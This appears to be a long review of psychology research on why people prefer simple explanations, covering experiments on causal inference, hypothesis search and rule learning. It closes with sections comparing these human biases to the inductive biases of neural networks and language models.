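Participants included H 44% of the time in the chain and 83% of the time in the fork, whereas people who counted every disease would leave it out of both. This fits what Pacer and Lombrozo call root simplicity, which counts only the causes that an explanation leaves unexplained. The analysis included only 36 participants, but larger experiments gave the same pattern.

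Description length can agree with root simplicity if the code uses known causal links. Suppose an unexplained disease takes 3 bits to state, and a disease that follows from one already stated takes none. The fork explanation with H then takes 3 bits and the one without it takes 6, while both chain explanations take 3. Counting the words in each explanation would give a different answer, because the explanation with H lists more diseases.

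People might also have assumed that T and M rarely occur together unless H causes them, which would make H the more probable explanation in the fork. To test this, Pacer and Lombrozo showed 291 other participants the disease records of 120 aliens, ten at a time for a few seconds. Cases without H were between a third and three times as common as cases with H. In the chain, choices matched these frequencies, with no further preference. In the fork, people favoured the single root cause, with a fitted prior of .69 (about 2.2 to 1) for the explanation with H. They also gave the frequencies too little weight, as the slope was only 0.5.

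Choosing an explanation can also change what people remember. In an earlier study by Lombrozo, students watched aliens take tests for each disease. When the single disease was half as probable as the pair, students who chose the single disease later estimated that 19% of aliens had it, while those who chose the pair estimated 8%. The true figure was 7%. The students who chose the single disease might have done so because they already misremembered how common it was. Pacer and Lombrozo therefore asked some people to estimate frequencies before explaining and others afterwards. When the records did not favour H, people who chose it exaggerated its frequency more if they had explained first, so explaining caused at least part of the error.

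Only about half of the participants in these experiments passed the checks on whether they understood the causal structure. The results therefore describe fairly careful readers, and might differ in a group that found the material easier.

### Children and a toy with coloured chips

In *Occam's Rattle* (2012), Bonawitz and Lombrozo replaced diseases with a toy that had a light and a fan. A red chip turned on the light, a green chip turned on the fan, and a blue chip turned on both. The experimenter then knocked over a bag of chips, apparently by accident, and the light and fan both came on. She said that one or two chips might have fallen into the toy and asked which ones. The table shows the answers of four- and five-year-olds and of adults, with 16 people in each group.

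| Chips in the bag | Children: blue | Children: red and green | Adults: blue | Adults: red and green |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 blue, 3 red, 3 green | 8 | 1 | 6 | 10 |
| 1 blue, 6 red, 6 green | 10 | 3 | 2 | 14 |
| 1 blue, 12 red, 12 green | 6 | 9 | 3 | 13 |
| 1 blue, 18 red, 18 green | 5 | 10 | 1 | 15 |

The remaining children gave other answers, such as a blue chip and a red one. Children took the numbers of chips into account but started with a strong preference for one chip, while the adults' answers can be explained without such a preference. A second experiment used a mechanical claw that picked up one or two chips equally often, and new colours that did not match the parts of the toy. Children's answers followed the same pattern, but when the same children were given a second bag with different numbers of chips, more than half repeated their first answer.

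Bonawitz and Lombrozo suggest that adults could work out the probabilities for this toy but not for the alien diseases. If so, adults still prefer simple explanations but are better than children at working out probabilities. Asking children to explain may strengthen this preference. Psychonomic Society's *The Progress of Understanding Explanations* describes a study by Walker and colleagues in which five-year-olds favoured simple causes of plant sickness more strongly when the experimenter asked them why the plants were sick. Four- and six-year-olds showed no such effect, so the evidence is modest.

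### Ignoring absent causes

"The clock has worn gears" can mean that it has worn gears and perhaps other faults, or that it has worn gears and no other faults. Which meaning is intended can change which explanation is more probable. *Inside Ockham's Razor* (Vrantsidis and Lombrozo, 2024) tested whether people take absent causes into account, using museum clocks that run slow and skip hours. Misplaced spring-plugs (cause A) always produce both problems. Worn gears (cause B) always make a clock run slow, and a winding malfunction (cause C) always makes it skip hours.

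Suppose that each fault occurs independently in 80% of clocks. Someone who ignores absent causes compares the probability of A, which is 80%, with the probability of B and C, which is .8 × .8 = 64%. The single fault looks more probable, by 80 to 64. Counting the absent causes reverses the result:

A, but not B or C: .8 × .2 × .2 = 3.2%

B and C, but not A: .8 × .8 × .2 = 12.8%

Two faults are now four times as probable as one, because the single-fault explanation requires two common faults to be absent. If each fault occurs in only 20% of clocks, the single fault is more probable under both methods, by 20 to 4 when ignoring absences and by 12.8 to 3.2 when counting them. When every fault has probability p, ignoring absences gives odds of 1/p in favour of one fault, which always exceed 1. Counting them gives odds of (1 − p)/p, so two faults are more probable whenever p is above one half.

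In the first study, 291 people compared explanations that explicitly ruled out the other faults. They answered on a scale from −5 to 5, where positive numbers indicate a preference for the single fault. The mean was 1.84 when faults were rare. When faults were common, it should have been equally far below zero, but it was 1.13. Other participants judged which combination a randomly chosen clock was more likely to have, without hearing about any problems. Their means were 0.82 for rare faults and 0.11 for common ones.

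Among people who had judged both rare and common faults after hearing about the clock's problems, 43% favoured the single fault every time, as they would if they ignored the faults each explanation ruled out. Only 14% switched to two faults when faults were common, and many others fitted neither pattern. People still favoured the single fault in a follow-up where they rated all eight combinations of present and absent faults, which made it harder to overlook what each combination ruled out.

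A general liking for single causes could produce these results too, so Vrantsidis and Lombrozo changed how much the absences mattered. In one story, refilling machine A takes four ounces of oil, and refilling machine B or C takes two. Exactly four ounces are missing from the store. Refilling all three would have used eight, so anyone who attributes the loss to refilling A must also assume that nobody refilled B or C. The unwarranted preference for the simpler explanation was weaker in stories like this, even though the number of causes was the same. This is good evidence that the preference comes partly from inattention to absent causes.

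But it cannot explain the prior of 4 to 1. Lombrozo calculated her odds without counting the absence of other diseases, because she thought an answer like "Treda has Tritchet's syndrome" would naturally be read as leaving open whether Treda had others. People favoured the single disease even beyond those odds. If the students took the answer to mean Tritchet's syndrome alone, their error was much larger. In the most extreme version, 610 and 620 of the 750 aliens had the other two diseases, so very few could have had only Tritchet's syndrome. On that reading, the pair was about 290 times as probable as the single disease, rather than 10 times.

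Bonawitz and Lombrozo's toy experiment has the same ambiguity. They chose the numbers of chips in the first bag so that drawing a blue chip, with or without another chip, was as probable as drawing a red and a green one. Drawing only a blue chip was a third as probable. The adults who mostly answered "red and green" may have noticed this difference, and the children who answered "blue" may have ignored the chips that did not fall in.

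### Simplicity for the prior, complexity for the fit

In all these experiments, causes always produced their effects, so every explanation fitted perfectly. But real diseases often fail to cause their usual symptoms. Johnson, Valenti and Keil (2019), in *Simplicity and Complexity Preferences in Causal Explanation*, propose that when causes are unreliable, people use two opposing shortcuts. They treat a simple explanation as more probable in advance, and a complex one as a better fit to the observations. The second shortcut had already appeared in the scatterplot experiments, where people thought more complex curves fitted the points more closely even when they did not.

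One group judged whether a random elf was more likely to have one particular disease or two others. On a scale from −5 (one disease) to 5 (two diseases), the mean was −2.19. Another group judged which elf was more likely to develop a certain pair of symptoms, one with the single disease or one with the other two. Their mean was 1.41, in favour of two diseases. Participants read only that the diseases "can" cause the symptoms, so they had no figures for either judgment.

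If people expect complex explanations to fit better, their preference for simple ones should weaken when causes are unreliable. In a second study, the mean preference for one disease was 3.8 points when diseases always caused their symptoms, and fell to 3.0, 2.5 and 2.5 as the diseases became less reliable. Johnson and colleagues kept the symptoms about equally likely under both explanations. For example, the single disease caused both symptoms 80% of the time, while each disease in the two-disease explanation caused its symptom 90% of the time (.9 × .9 is about .8). But people may have compared 90 with 80 without multiplying. Johnson and colleagues reply that the gap between the numbers kept growing while the preference levelled off. This makes it less plausible that people simply compared the numbers, but doesn't rule it out, because the preference did fall over the first two steps.

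Vrantsidis and Lombrozo (2022), in *Simplicity as a Cue to Probability*, asked 233 people to estimate separately each explanation's prior probability and how likely it was to produce the symptoms. The average prior was 33% for one disease and 23% for two, which agrees with Johnson and colleagues. The average likelihood was also higher for one disease (81% compared with 66%), which is the opposite of what Johnson and colleagues found. In a supplementary study, Vrantsidis and Lombrozo replicated both likelihood results and traced the difference to what the stories implied about independence.

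If a disease produces all its usual symptoms together 81% of the time, an alien with one disease has both symptoms 81% of the time. An alien with two diseases has both only if each disease produces its own symptom, which happens .81 × .81 = 66% of the time. People's average estimates matched these figures. If a single disease instead produces each of its symptoms separately, it also has to succeed twice, and the advantage disappears. So the estimates of fit may reflect sensible assumptions about diseases more than any feeling about simplicity. Those assumptions do not explain why people in the elf study favoured two diseases, which still looks like a preference for complexity.

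Vrantsidis and Lombrozo also found that the estimates did not fully account for people's final judgments. After seeing the symptoms, people rated the single disease 36 points out of 100 higher than two diseases, and 27 of those points remained after a statistical adjustment for the estimated priors and likelihoods. But the adjustment treated their effects as additive, whereas Bayes' rule multiplies them. Bayes' rule gives 64% to one disease and 36% to two when applied to the average estimates, a gap of 28 points, so much of the 27-point remainder may need no separate explanation.

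In a second study, Vrantsidis and Lombrozo supplied the priors and likelihoods. Simplicity then had less influence than before on how probable people thought an explanation was, but about as much influence on how satisfying they found it. Some of the appeal of a simple explanation therefore seems unrelated to its probability.

### When people prefer more causes

Outside the laboratory, people often like explanations with many causes. *Explanatory preferences for complexity matching* (Lim and Oppenheimer, 2020) describes a 2017 experiment by Jeffrey Zemla and colleagues on real questions, such as why China's population was not falling after 35 years of the one-child policy. One answer was that the policy exempted ethnic minorities and rural families. Another was that people were living longer and wealthy couples could pay the fines, and a third combined the two. Participants rated the combined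 answers higher, with 75 of the 90 doing so on average across six questions. In answers taken from an internet forum, quality also rose with the number of unexplained causes (a correlation of .64), the opposite of what root simplicity predicts.

The joint answer cannot be more probable than either of its parts, since it is true only if both parts are. But Zemla and colleagues asked people how good each answer was, and people may have taken the stated causes for granted. If so, extra causes would improve an explanation by making the event seem more inevitable. One disease already made Treda's symptoms inevitable, so adding another could not improve the explanation. The joint answers were also longer and more informative, so people might have preferred them even without considering the number of causes.

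In *Not so simple! Causal mechanisms increase preference for complex explanations* (2023), Zemla and colleagues found that people favoured simple explanations less when the explanations described mechanisms, meaning how each cause brings about its effect. A complex explanation has more causal links, so it can include more mechanisms, which can give people a stronger sense of understanding. This reason for valuing an explanation also has little to do with whether the explanation is true.

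The arrangement of the causes also matters. *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations* reports an experiment with 544 adults. They preferred one cause to two most strongly when there were two separate effects to explain, as in the alien stories. The preference was modest when two causes had to act together to produce a single effect, and it reversed when either cause would have been enough. In that last case, if each cause works 80% of the time, adding a second raises the probability of the effect from 80% to 96%, so a preference for inevitability would explain the reversal.

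Lim and Oppenheimer propose that people want an explanation to be as complex as the event it explains. They had 286 people read about events such as a university having a great year. Some people read one detail about the event and others read three. On a scale from 1 to 9, people expected a satisfying explanation to have a complexity of 4.95 after one detail and 5.59 after three. The difference was similar in all four stories, which included a losing baseball team and a failing employee. People showed the same tendency in further studies when they wrote their own explanations or judged ones they read.

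Matching could reconcile the alien diseases with the questions about China, because the aliens' symptoms are much simpler events. But an ordinary trade-off between prior and fit makes the same prediction, because three pieces of news are three observations and a single cause is less likely to account for all of them. To show that people value matching for its own sake, an experiment would need an event with many details that one cause fully explains. If people still wanted several causes, the need for a good fit could not be the reason.

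People's preference for simple explanations also depends on their expectations about the subject. Johnson and colleagues found that the preference is stronger for physical systems than for social ones. People seem to know that one person's decision to move house may have many causes. A prior that depended only on the number of causes would be the same for physical and social systems.

### Accuracy, efficiency and usefulness

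Lombrozo and Johnson et al. both treat simplicity mainly as a guide to accuracy. When causes are rare and independent, one cause is more probable than two, so a rule that favours fewer causes will often be right. This would explain why the preference for fewer causes weakened when people learned how common each combination was, and why adults did not need it for the coloured chips. Whether simpler scientific models predict better is a separate matter, because these experiments involve known causes of a single event and leave little room for overfitting.

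Sehl, Denison and Friedman instead propose that people judge explanations much as they judge ways of getting something done. Neuroscience News' *Why We're Wired to Love Simple Solutions* describes their seven experiments, with 2,820 participants. People learned about a simple and a complex method of producing an outcome, then judged which was more appealing, either as an explanation of the outcome or as a way to produce it. They preferred the simple method for both purposes when they had no statistics, but both preferences often shrank or reversed when they learned how reliable or common the causes were.

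The similarity between the two kinds of judgment supports the efficiency account, since someone choosing a method is not trying to work out what happened. But accuracy and efficiency are hard to separate here, because methods with fewer parts also fail less often. If each part works 90% of the time, a method with two parts succeeds only 81% of the time. A sharper test would vary how often people had used each method in the past while keeping its reliability and number of steps the same. Past use should matter a great deal to someone explaining an outcome, but very little to someone choosing the most efficient way to produce it.

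Pacer and Lombrozo tested a third idea, that a single root cause is useful because it helps people predict and control many effects. They returned to the fork, in which H can cause both T and M, and varied how strongly H was linked to the other two diseases. With a weak link, 46% of the aliens with H had both T and M, compared with 44% of those without H. With a strong link, the figures were 95% and 36%. In every version, 18 aliens had all three diseases and 36 had only T and M, so the explanation with H was always half as probable as the one without it.

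People chose H more often as the link became stronger. Even with the weak link, 52.5% chose it, compared with the 33% that probability matching predicts. Accuracy cannot explain the increase, because the probabilities of the two explanations stayed the same. Description length cannot explain it either if the code matches the frequencies, because the explanation with H is then exactly 1 bit longer in every version. A strong root cause is more useful, though, because treating H would prevent T and M in most of the aliens who have H only if H usually causes them.

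## How limited search and background knowledge change what people infer

In most of the experiments on explanations, participants chose between options the researchers had written. Usually people have to think of the hypotheses themselves, and there are far too many to consider. Three components can form 25 causal networks without loops, four can form 543, and five can form 29,281. An ideal Bayesian learner would give each network a prior and update all of them after every observation. If people instead try a few hypotheses one after another, their conclusions also depend on where they start and what they try next.

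### Editing one hypothesis at a time

*Formalizing Neurath's Ship* (Bramley, Dayan and colleagues, 2016) describes a learner who holds only one causal model and revises it link by link. The title refers to the philosopher Otto Neurath's comparison of theorists to sailors rebuilding their ship at sea, one beam at a time. After each observation, the learner picks a pair of components and, keeping the rest of the model fixed, compares three possibilities: no link, or a link in either direction. The better a possibility explains the recent evidence, the more likely the learner is to choose it. After a few such steps, the learner stops and, if the model has changed, forgets the evidence behind the change.

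A simplified version shows why the order of evidence matters. Suppose component A turns on B, and B turns on C. Each link works 90% of the time, and any component comes on by itself 10% of the time. A component with one active cause is on with probability 1 − .9 × .1 = .91, and a component with two active causes is on with probability .99. The learner starts by assuming there are no links. After each test, the learner considers a link from the component just switched on to each component that came on, and adds the link only if it makes the result at least twice as probable.

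There are two tests. Switching on A turns on both B and C, and switching on B turns on C but not A.

| Order | Component switched on | Proposed link | Probability without link | Probability with link | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A first | A | A to B | .10 | .91 | Keep |
| A first | A | A to C | .10 | .91 | Keep |
| A first | B | B to C | .10 | .91 | Keep |
| B first | B | B to C | .10 | .91 | Keep |
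| B first | A | A to B | .10 | .91 | Keep |
| B first | A | A to C | .91 | .99 | Reject |

A learner who tests A first ends up with three links, including an unnecessary one from A to C. The second test gives no reason to remove that link, because A is off. A learner who tests B first ends up with the true model, because B already explains why C came on. In either order, an ideal Bayesian with equal priors would favour the three-link model by 1.09 to 1, and even a weak simplicity prior would reverse that preference.

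In a third test, the learner could switch on A while holding B off. If C stays off, the odds are 10 to 1 in favour of the true model. But a learner who drew the link from A to C before finding the other two links has no reason to hold B off.

### How people revise causal models

Bramley and colleagues analysed three experiments in which people tested systems like this on a screen and drew their best guess after every test. In one, 120 people investigated ten systems with three or four components. After each test they had to redraw every link without a record of earlier tests or their previous drawing, so they could not keep an old answer by leaving it alone.

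People's drawings still changed gradually. With three components, people changed an average of 0.92 links from one drawing to the next, compared with 1.47 for a simulated learner that sampled a new hypothesis from the full posterior each time. With four components, the averages were 1.69 and 2.94. A simulated link-by-link learner changed even fewer links than people did, averaging 0.50 with three components and 0.55 with four. Careless answers probably explain part of that gap, because people who scored well above chance made smaller changes than the rest.

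In another experiment, 17 of 111 students also made the mistake from the worked example, adding an unnecessary third link to a chain of two. On a later chain, 11 students made it, but only one of them had made it the first time. A fixed preference for fully connected systems would have led the same people to make the mistake both times, so the error seems to depend on how a particular search happens to go. It also goes against a preference for simplicity, since the mistaken model has more links than the true one.

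Bramley and colleagues fitted six models to each of the 370 participants separately. The table shows how many people each model described best.

| Model | People |
|---|---|
| Keeps a hypothesis until surprised, then draws a new one from the posterior | 102 |
| Edits link by link towards a better fit | 85 |
| Links whatever is switched on directly to whatever comes on | 80 |
| Makes small random edits | 70 |
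| Ideal Bayesian, with some random error | 29 |
| Guesses | 4 |

The link-by-link model had the best overall fit, although the third model did better in one experiment. For most people, its fitted search was typically only one or two proposals per test. The count of 85 may be too low, because the researchers' method often misclassified simulated link-by-link learners as random editors. Even with a perfect method, a single model probably wouldn't describe everyone, because people differ in how they search, much as they differ in how strongly they penalise flexible shapes in the task with dots.

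People's final drawings, when combined, resembled the ideal posterior, although fewer than one person in twelve was best described as an ideal Bayesian. As with Rational Rules, a Bayesian model can therefore fit the average answers even if each person holds only one hypothesis.

### When an early idea puts a later one within reach

A short search can still reach a complex hypothesis if the learner already has some of the parts. Zhao, Lucas and Bramley (2023), in *A model of conceptual bootstrapping in human cognition*, tested this with 570 people and a set of "magic eggs". When an egg touches a stick made of segments, the stick changes length. The true rule was to multiply the number of segments by the egg's stripes and then subtract its spots. A stick of three segments that meets an egg with two stripes and one spot therefore ends up with 2 × 3 − 1 = 5 segments. (Half of the experiments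 swapped the roles of stripes and spots.)

Everyone in the main comparison saw the same six examples, but one group began with the three easy ones, which involved only stripes, and the other began with the three hard ones. After all six, 37.8% of the first group wrote down the true rule, compared with 6% of the second. The first group also got 44.7% of its predictions about new cases right, compared with 22.6% for the second group and about 6% expected from guessing. Forgetting can't be the main reason for these differences, because all six examples stayed on the screen.

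After three examples, 89% of the people who started with the hard examples had written a complicated rule, such as one with separate cases for more stripes than spots, equal numbers, and more spots than stripes. Half of these people kept their rule or made it more elaborate when they saw the easy examples, even though a much shorter rule now fitted all the examples.

Zhao and colleagues explain the results with a grammar that grows as the learner stores useful rules, each of which can then be reused as a single symbol. Suppose, for illustration, that every symbol takes 3 bits. The five symbols in "stripes × segments − spots" then take 15 bits. A learner who has stored "stripes × segments" can write the same rule with three symbols, or 9 bits. The rival rule "stripes × (segments − spots)" still takes 15 bits, so the prior odds favor the first rule by 2^6, or 64 to 1.

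In a test of this prediction, another group learned about stripes first and then saw only eggs with one stripe, for which the two rules always agree. As predicted, more people gave the first rule (24.5%) than the second (one person). A model with a fixed grammar, based on Rational Rules, assigned the two rules equal probability. It also failed to predict the difference between the groups that started with easy and hard examples, because it tended to find the true rule in either order.

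Reversing the lessons should then reverse the preference, since people who first store "segments − spots" can build the rival rule more easily. The share who gave the first rule did fall, to 8.7% from 25.4% in a comparison group, but those 11 people still outnumbered the five who gave the rival rule. Zhao and colleagues suggest that people like to combine ideas by adding or subtracting, and that some reread the examples in a different order. School arithmetic, in which multiplication comes before subtraction, may also have led people towards the first rule.

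### Finding rules for lists

The rule about eggs has only five symbols. Rule, Piantadosi and colleagues (2024) studied a much wider range of rules in *Symbolic metaprogram search improves learning efficiency and explains rule learning in humans*. Participants saw a list of numbers, typed the list they thought a hidden rule would turn it into, and then saw the correct answer. They had 11 attempts at each rule. The main analysis covers 100 rules and 389 people.

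Average accuracy was 52%, but it ranged from 4% to 87% depending on the rule. Nearly everyone learned "write each number twice" within three examples. About half never learned a rule that outputs the third, second and first numbers, then a 4, then the fifth and seventh numbers. People also differed widely. Of the 100 rules, 99 were learned by at least one person within eight attempts, but only two were learned by everyone who tried them. Programming experience made little difference. People with none averaged 49%, and those with substantial experience averaged 53%.

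The most literal way to apply a simplicity prior is to try programs in order of length and stop at the first that fits. Rule and colleagues tested a model that does roughly this. Even with more than a million steps per attempt, it did no better than the bottom quarter of people. The number of programs grows exponentially with length, so the model spends its time on short programs that do not work. A second model, Fleet, edits one program at a time and favours short ones. It matched people's performance when given 500,000 steps per attempt but did much worse with 5,000.

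People have time for far fewer than 500,000 steps. Their median response time was 14.7 seconds, which allows about 3,000 steps at 5 milliseconds each, or about 30 at half a second each.

Rule and colleagues built a model, MPL, that works backwards from the examples. It can start with a program that memorises them and then apply operations that revise it. One operation compares similar lines and replaces the parts that differ with a variable. For example, it would turn "1 becomes 1, 1" and "3 becomes 3, 3" into "x becomes x, x". The model stayed close to its full performance with 5,000 steps per attempt, and was still within the human range with 20 steps.

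The researchers designed most of the problems to suit such operations, so this is a biased estimate of how efficient the approach is in general. The model also failed to learn some rules that most people learned, including reversing a list and finding its largest number. Its success is evidence that people need some way to extract structure from examples, but weaker evidence that they use these particular operations.

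MPL measures simplicity by both the length of the final program and the length of the instructions that produce it from the examples. Versions that used only one of these measures did far worse. Some rules, like the one that rearranges six numbers, are long to state but can be derived in a few instructions. If people are sensitive to both lengths, the difficulty of a rule reflects how it is derived as well as how it is stated.

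### Balloons and other familiar things

Background knowledge can also guide people's search. Pazzani (1990), in *The Influence of Prior Knowledge on Concept Acquisition*, showed 88 students photographs of an adult or a child with a balloon. The balloon was small or large and yellow or purple, and the person was stretching it or dipping it in water. Half of the students predicted whether each photograph was an "alpha", and the other half predicted whether the person would manage to inflate the balloon. The instructions differed in only one line. The table shows the average trial on which students made their last mistake.

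| Rule | "Is it an alpha?" | "Will it inflate?" |
|---|---|---|
| Small and yellow | 18.0 | 29.1 |
| Adult or stretched | 30.8 | 9.4 |

Both rules have a Boolean complexity of 2. Without relevant knowledge, students found the "and" rule easier, as in earlier research. With relevant knowledge, they found the "or" rule far easier, because adults are strong and a stretched balloon is easier to blow up. Knowledge also seems to have made "small and yellow" harder to learn, presumably because students kept testing age and stretching.

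Pazzani reproduced this order with a program that holds one rule at a time and changes it only after a mistake. When knowledge applies, the program might start with "adults can inflate balloons". After an example in which a child inflates a stretched balloon, it adds "or stretched", which completes the rule. Without knowledge, it starts with all four features of the first positive example and drops them one at a time. This leads to "and" rules, and the program tries "or" only after those fail. The usual advantage of "and" could therefore come from where people start searching, even if their prior doesn't favor "and".

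In 1994, Gregory Murphy and Paul Allopenna found that people learned categories whose features fitted a theme, such as vehicles built for the jungle or the Arctic, faster than categories with the same formal structure but no theme. In *Category Learning With Minimal Prior Knowledge* (2000), Kaplan and Murphy found that one thematic feature among six was enough to speed up learning. People also learned the unrelated features, so prior knowledge did more than draw their attention to the thematic feature.

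Researchers can also teach people background knowledge in the laboratory, so that they don't have to guess what people already believe. In the experiments described in *Learning Sets of Related Concepts*, people first learned background concepts from examples. *Experiment 1 Results*, a summary of this work, reports that people needed 27.6 trials when the concepts fitted together logically and 50.4 when they only shared features. The evidence is fairly weak, because the study was small and the difference is significant only in a one-sided test.

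### Has only the language changed?

A defender of simplicity can reply that these results are consistent with the theory, because a stored rule adds a new term to the learner's hypothesis language. In a story about balloons, "adult" and "stretched" then have shorter descriptions than "yellow". On this account, people still choose the shortest hypothesis, but their background knowledge changes which one is shortest.

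Sterkenburg's argument about codes implies that this reply is always available. If Pazzani's students had learned "small and yellow" faster in the inflation task, someone could have given short codewords to "small" and "yellow" instead.

The reply can be tested if researchers set the new code lengths without using the results they want to explain. For the balloons, one group could rate how much each feature matters for inflation, and researchers could turn the ratings into code lengths before testing anyone else. If "adult" and "stretched" have short codewords, "adult and stretched" should be easier to learn in the inflation task. Pazzani's program leads to the same prediction, since it needs 3.6 trials with the knowledge and 5.5 without it. But even if the prediction held, simplicity would explain only part of the result, because the short codewords would come from beliefs about strength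 and rubber.

The growing grammar for the magic eggs is the best support for the reply. It specifies in advance which pieces become short and when, and it correctly predicted which of two equally long rules people would choose. It also predicted a preference when the lessons were reversed, but that preference did not appear. The version that fitted best has an extra adjustable weight for how much people reprocess the examples in the opposite order. Adding this weight is reasonable because people could scroll back, but it makes the theory more flexible. Recording which examples people reread would help check whether the weight is justified.

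Limited search can change what people infer even when the language for describing hypotheses stays the same. With a fixed language and all the evidence available, a prior leads to the same answer whatever order the evidence came in. A learner who forgets old tests, or never considers removing a link from a hypothesis, can reach different answers depending on the order, even though the length of each hypothesis stays the same.

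Showing people the hypothesis they missed would help separate the two explanations. If the students who drew an extra link had not thought of the simpler model, they should readily accept it once they see it and run the test that supports it. If they had considered it and found it improbable, seeing it again should change little. The same method would work for people who started with the hard eggs. If most of them immediately preferred the short rule to their own, their prior would have favoured simplicity even though their original answers did not show it.

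## Human judgment as a standard for the priors of AI systems

Like a person, an AI system that learns from examples has to choose among hypotheses that fit them equally well. Its inductive bias, meaning whatever makes it favour one generalisation over another, may differ greatly from a person's. Researchers have at least three reasons to want the two biases to be alike, each requiring different evidence: the system might learn from less data, be easier for people to predict, or be right more often.

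### Fast, predictable or right

*Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that people learn a language from 10 to 100 million words, whereas developers train large language models on trillions. It attributes the difference to inductive bias. To test whether a human-like bias would reduce the data a system needs, researchers could compare how many examples two copies of the system need when the copies differ only in their bias. They would also need a third copy with an equally strong bias of another kind, because any bias that suits the task reduces the data needed, whether or not people share it.

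A system is predictable when its users can anticipate its answers. Griffiths and colleagues point out that a learner told that the string "1,2 -> 3" is valid might then accept "3,4 -> 5", which continues along the number line, or "3,4 -> 3", which reuses a character from the example. Both answers are defensible, but a user who expects one and gets the other can't rely on the system. The obvious test is to ask people to predict the system's answers to new cases, including its mistakes. A match between the system's prior and the average human prior would be weaker evidence of predictability, because people differ so much.

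Measuring a system's accuracy requires checking its answers against the facts, regardless of how closely they resemble people's answers. Accuracy can conflict with predictability. In the story about museum clocks, people favoured a single fault even when two faults were four times as probable. A system with the same bias would be easy to predict but would wrongly favour the less probable explanation.

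### The bias that networks start with

The networks that Piasini and colleagues trained on dots and shapes learned their penalties from labelled answers. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) measured the bias a network has before it sees any data. They used functions that give a yes-or-no label to every combination of seven yes-or-no features. There are 2^7 = 128 combinations, so there are 2^128 functions, or about 3 × 10^38.

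Researchers estimated a network's prior by setting its weights at random 100 million times and recording which function it computed each time. They measured a function's complexity, K, by writing its 128 labels in a row and applying a Lempel-Ziv measure, which gives low scores to strings with many repeated stretches. The probability of a function fell roughly as 2^(−K), the same form as the simplicity prior in which each additional bit halves the probability.

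How quickly the prior falls with complexity matters because complex functions far outnumber simple ones. The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K, so a prior of 2^(−K) cancels the growth and makes every level of complexity about equally probable in total. If the prior were 2^(−0.9K) instead, functions of 100 bits would be 2^9, or 512, times as probable in total as functions of 10 bits.

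Mingard and colleagues weakened the bias in one type of network by choosing its starting weights from a wider range. They trained strongly and weakly biased networks on 64 of the 128 combinations and tested them on the rest. About 2 × 10^19 functions match all 64 training labels, and a learner that picks one of them at random gets half of the remaining labels wrong on average. The strongly biased network made far fewer errors than the weakly biased one when the target function was simple, but both did badly when it was very complex.

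This is good evidence that the bias helps, because the researchers changed it directly, which earlier studies had mostly been unable to do. They found a similar pattern with two standard image datasets, although those systems were too large for the full calculation. But averaged over all possible functions, no learner does better than any other, so a simplicity bias helps only because the functions people want networks to learn tend to be simple.

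### Tasks that need complex functions

Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, looked for practical tasks where the bias hurts. They changed a network's activation function, the rule each unit applies to its total input before passing on the result. The most common one, ReLU, contributes to the simplicity bias. It outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive inputs unchanged. They replaced it with a curve defined by about 50 adjustable points. An inner loop trained a network with a fixed curve, and an outer loop adjusted the curve so that freshly trained networks would do better on unseen data.

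The learned curves barely helped with classifying images. When the search started from ReLU, it ended near GeLU, a smooth variant already in wide use. The curves gave clear improvements when the researchers used the same images but required the network to output the label as a number, and the more accurate networks computed more complex functions. This version is harder, probably because a handwritten 4 can look much like a 9 although the two numbers are far apart, so the output has to change sharply between similar pictures. On 16 tabular datasets, where a change in the day of the week can alter the answer abruptly, the learned curves closed the performance gap between networks and decision trees.

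The outer loop rewarded accuracy, not complexity, so the researchers did not build the link between the two into the method. The link does not hold everywhere, since low complexity was best for some of the tables. On one set of images, networks with different activation functions reached different accuracies at the same complexity. An inductive bias evidently has features that a single simplicity score does not capture.

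Language models show a similar dependence on the task. *Language Models Can Benefit from Domain-Specific Inductive Biases* (Teney, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) trained over 6,000 small models on seven datasets of prose, computer code and mathematics. Tuning the activation functions to a dataset improved results on all seven, although the tuning passed only 128 numbers to each new model. Functions tuned on mathematics worked poorly for prose, but those tuned on prose worked reasonably well for mathematics. The models had at most 120 million parameters, and the advantage may shrink in larger ones. If it persists, no single prior, human or otherwise, would be the best standard for everything a language model learns from.

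A simple solution can also be a sign that a network has learned a shortcut, such as recognising cows by the grass behind them, which fails when the cow is on a beach. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* proposes a prior against simple solutions to problems that have gone unsolved for decades. One way to apply it is to train a small network first and check whether it does well on a hard problem, in which case the dataset probably contains a shortcut. This recommendation resembles the human tendency to expect complex events to have complex explanations.

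### Simple for a network and simple for a person

Networks and people may both be biased toward simplicity but differ in which hypotheses are simpler for them. The Lempel-Ziv measure uses only the list of labels. In Pazzani's balloon experiment, the rule "adult or stretched" gave the photographs the same labels under both sets of instructions, so any measure based on labels alone assigns it the same complexity in both cases. Yet students found it far easier to learn when they knew from the instructions that the labels were about inflating a balloon. A measure that fits people would have to take into account what the features mean.

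Teney and colleagues measured complexity by total variation, which adds up all the rises and falls of a function's output along a path between two inputs. A line that rises from 0 to 1, a line that falls from 1 to 0, and a staircase that climbs from 0 to 1 all have a total variation of 1, while a flat line has a total variation of 0. If the learners in the chains that Kalish and colleagues ran had favored simplicity on this measure, they would have preferred flat lines and shown no preference between rising and falling ones. Instead, most of the chains ended on rising lines and none on a flat one.

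Total variation and human judgment also disagree about repeating patterns. A sawtooth that goes up and down by 1 ten times has a total variation of 20, ten times that of a single tooth, but its description is short: "repeat this tooth". Some people readily continue such patterns, and the grammar of functions by Schulz and colleagues treats a repeating cycle as a basic part. Total variation is a reasonable tool for comparing networks, but a network that minimised it would not extend curves as people do. The simplicity bias of ordinary networks is therefore weak evidence that they already share the human prior.

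### Distilling a prior into a network

If a network's own bias is unsuitable, researchers can try to give it a different one. *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks* (McCoy and Griffiths, 2023) starts with a Bayesian model by Yuan Yang and Steven Piantadosi that learns formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by a rule. One such language contains AB, ABAB, ABABAB and so on. The model builds rules from a small set of operations and gives higher prior probabilities to rules that use fewer of them.

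McCoy and Griffiths drew thousands of languages from a prior of this kind and used them to choose a network's starting weights. In each round, a copy of the network trained on some strings from one language and was then tested on predicting others from the same language. The researchers adjusted the original network according to the copy's errors, so that the next copy would learn faster. This is called meta-learning because the network improves at learning new tasks.

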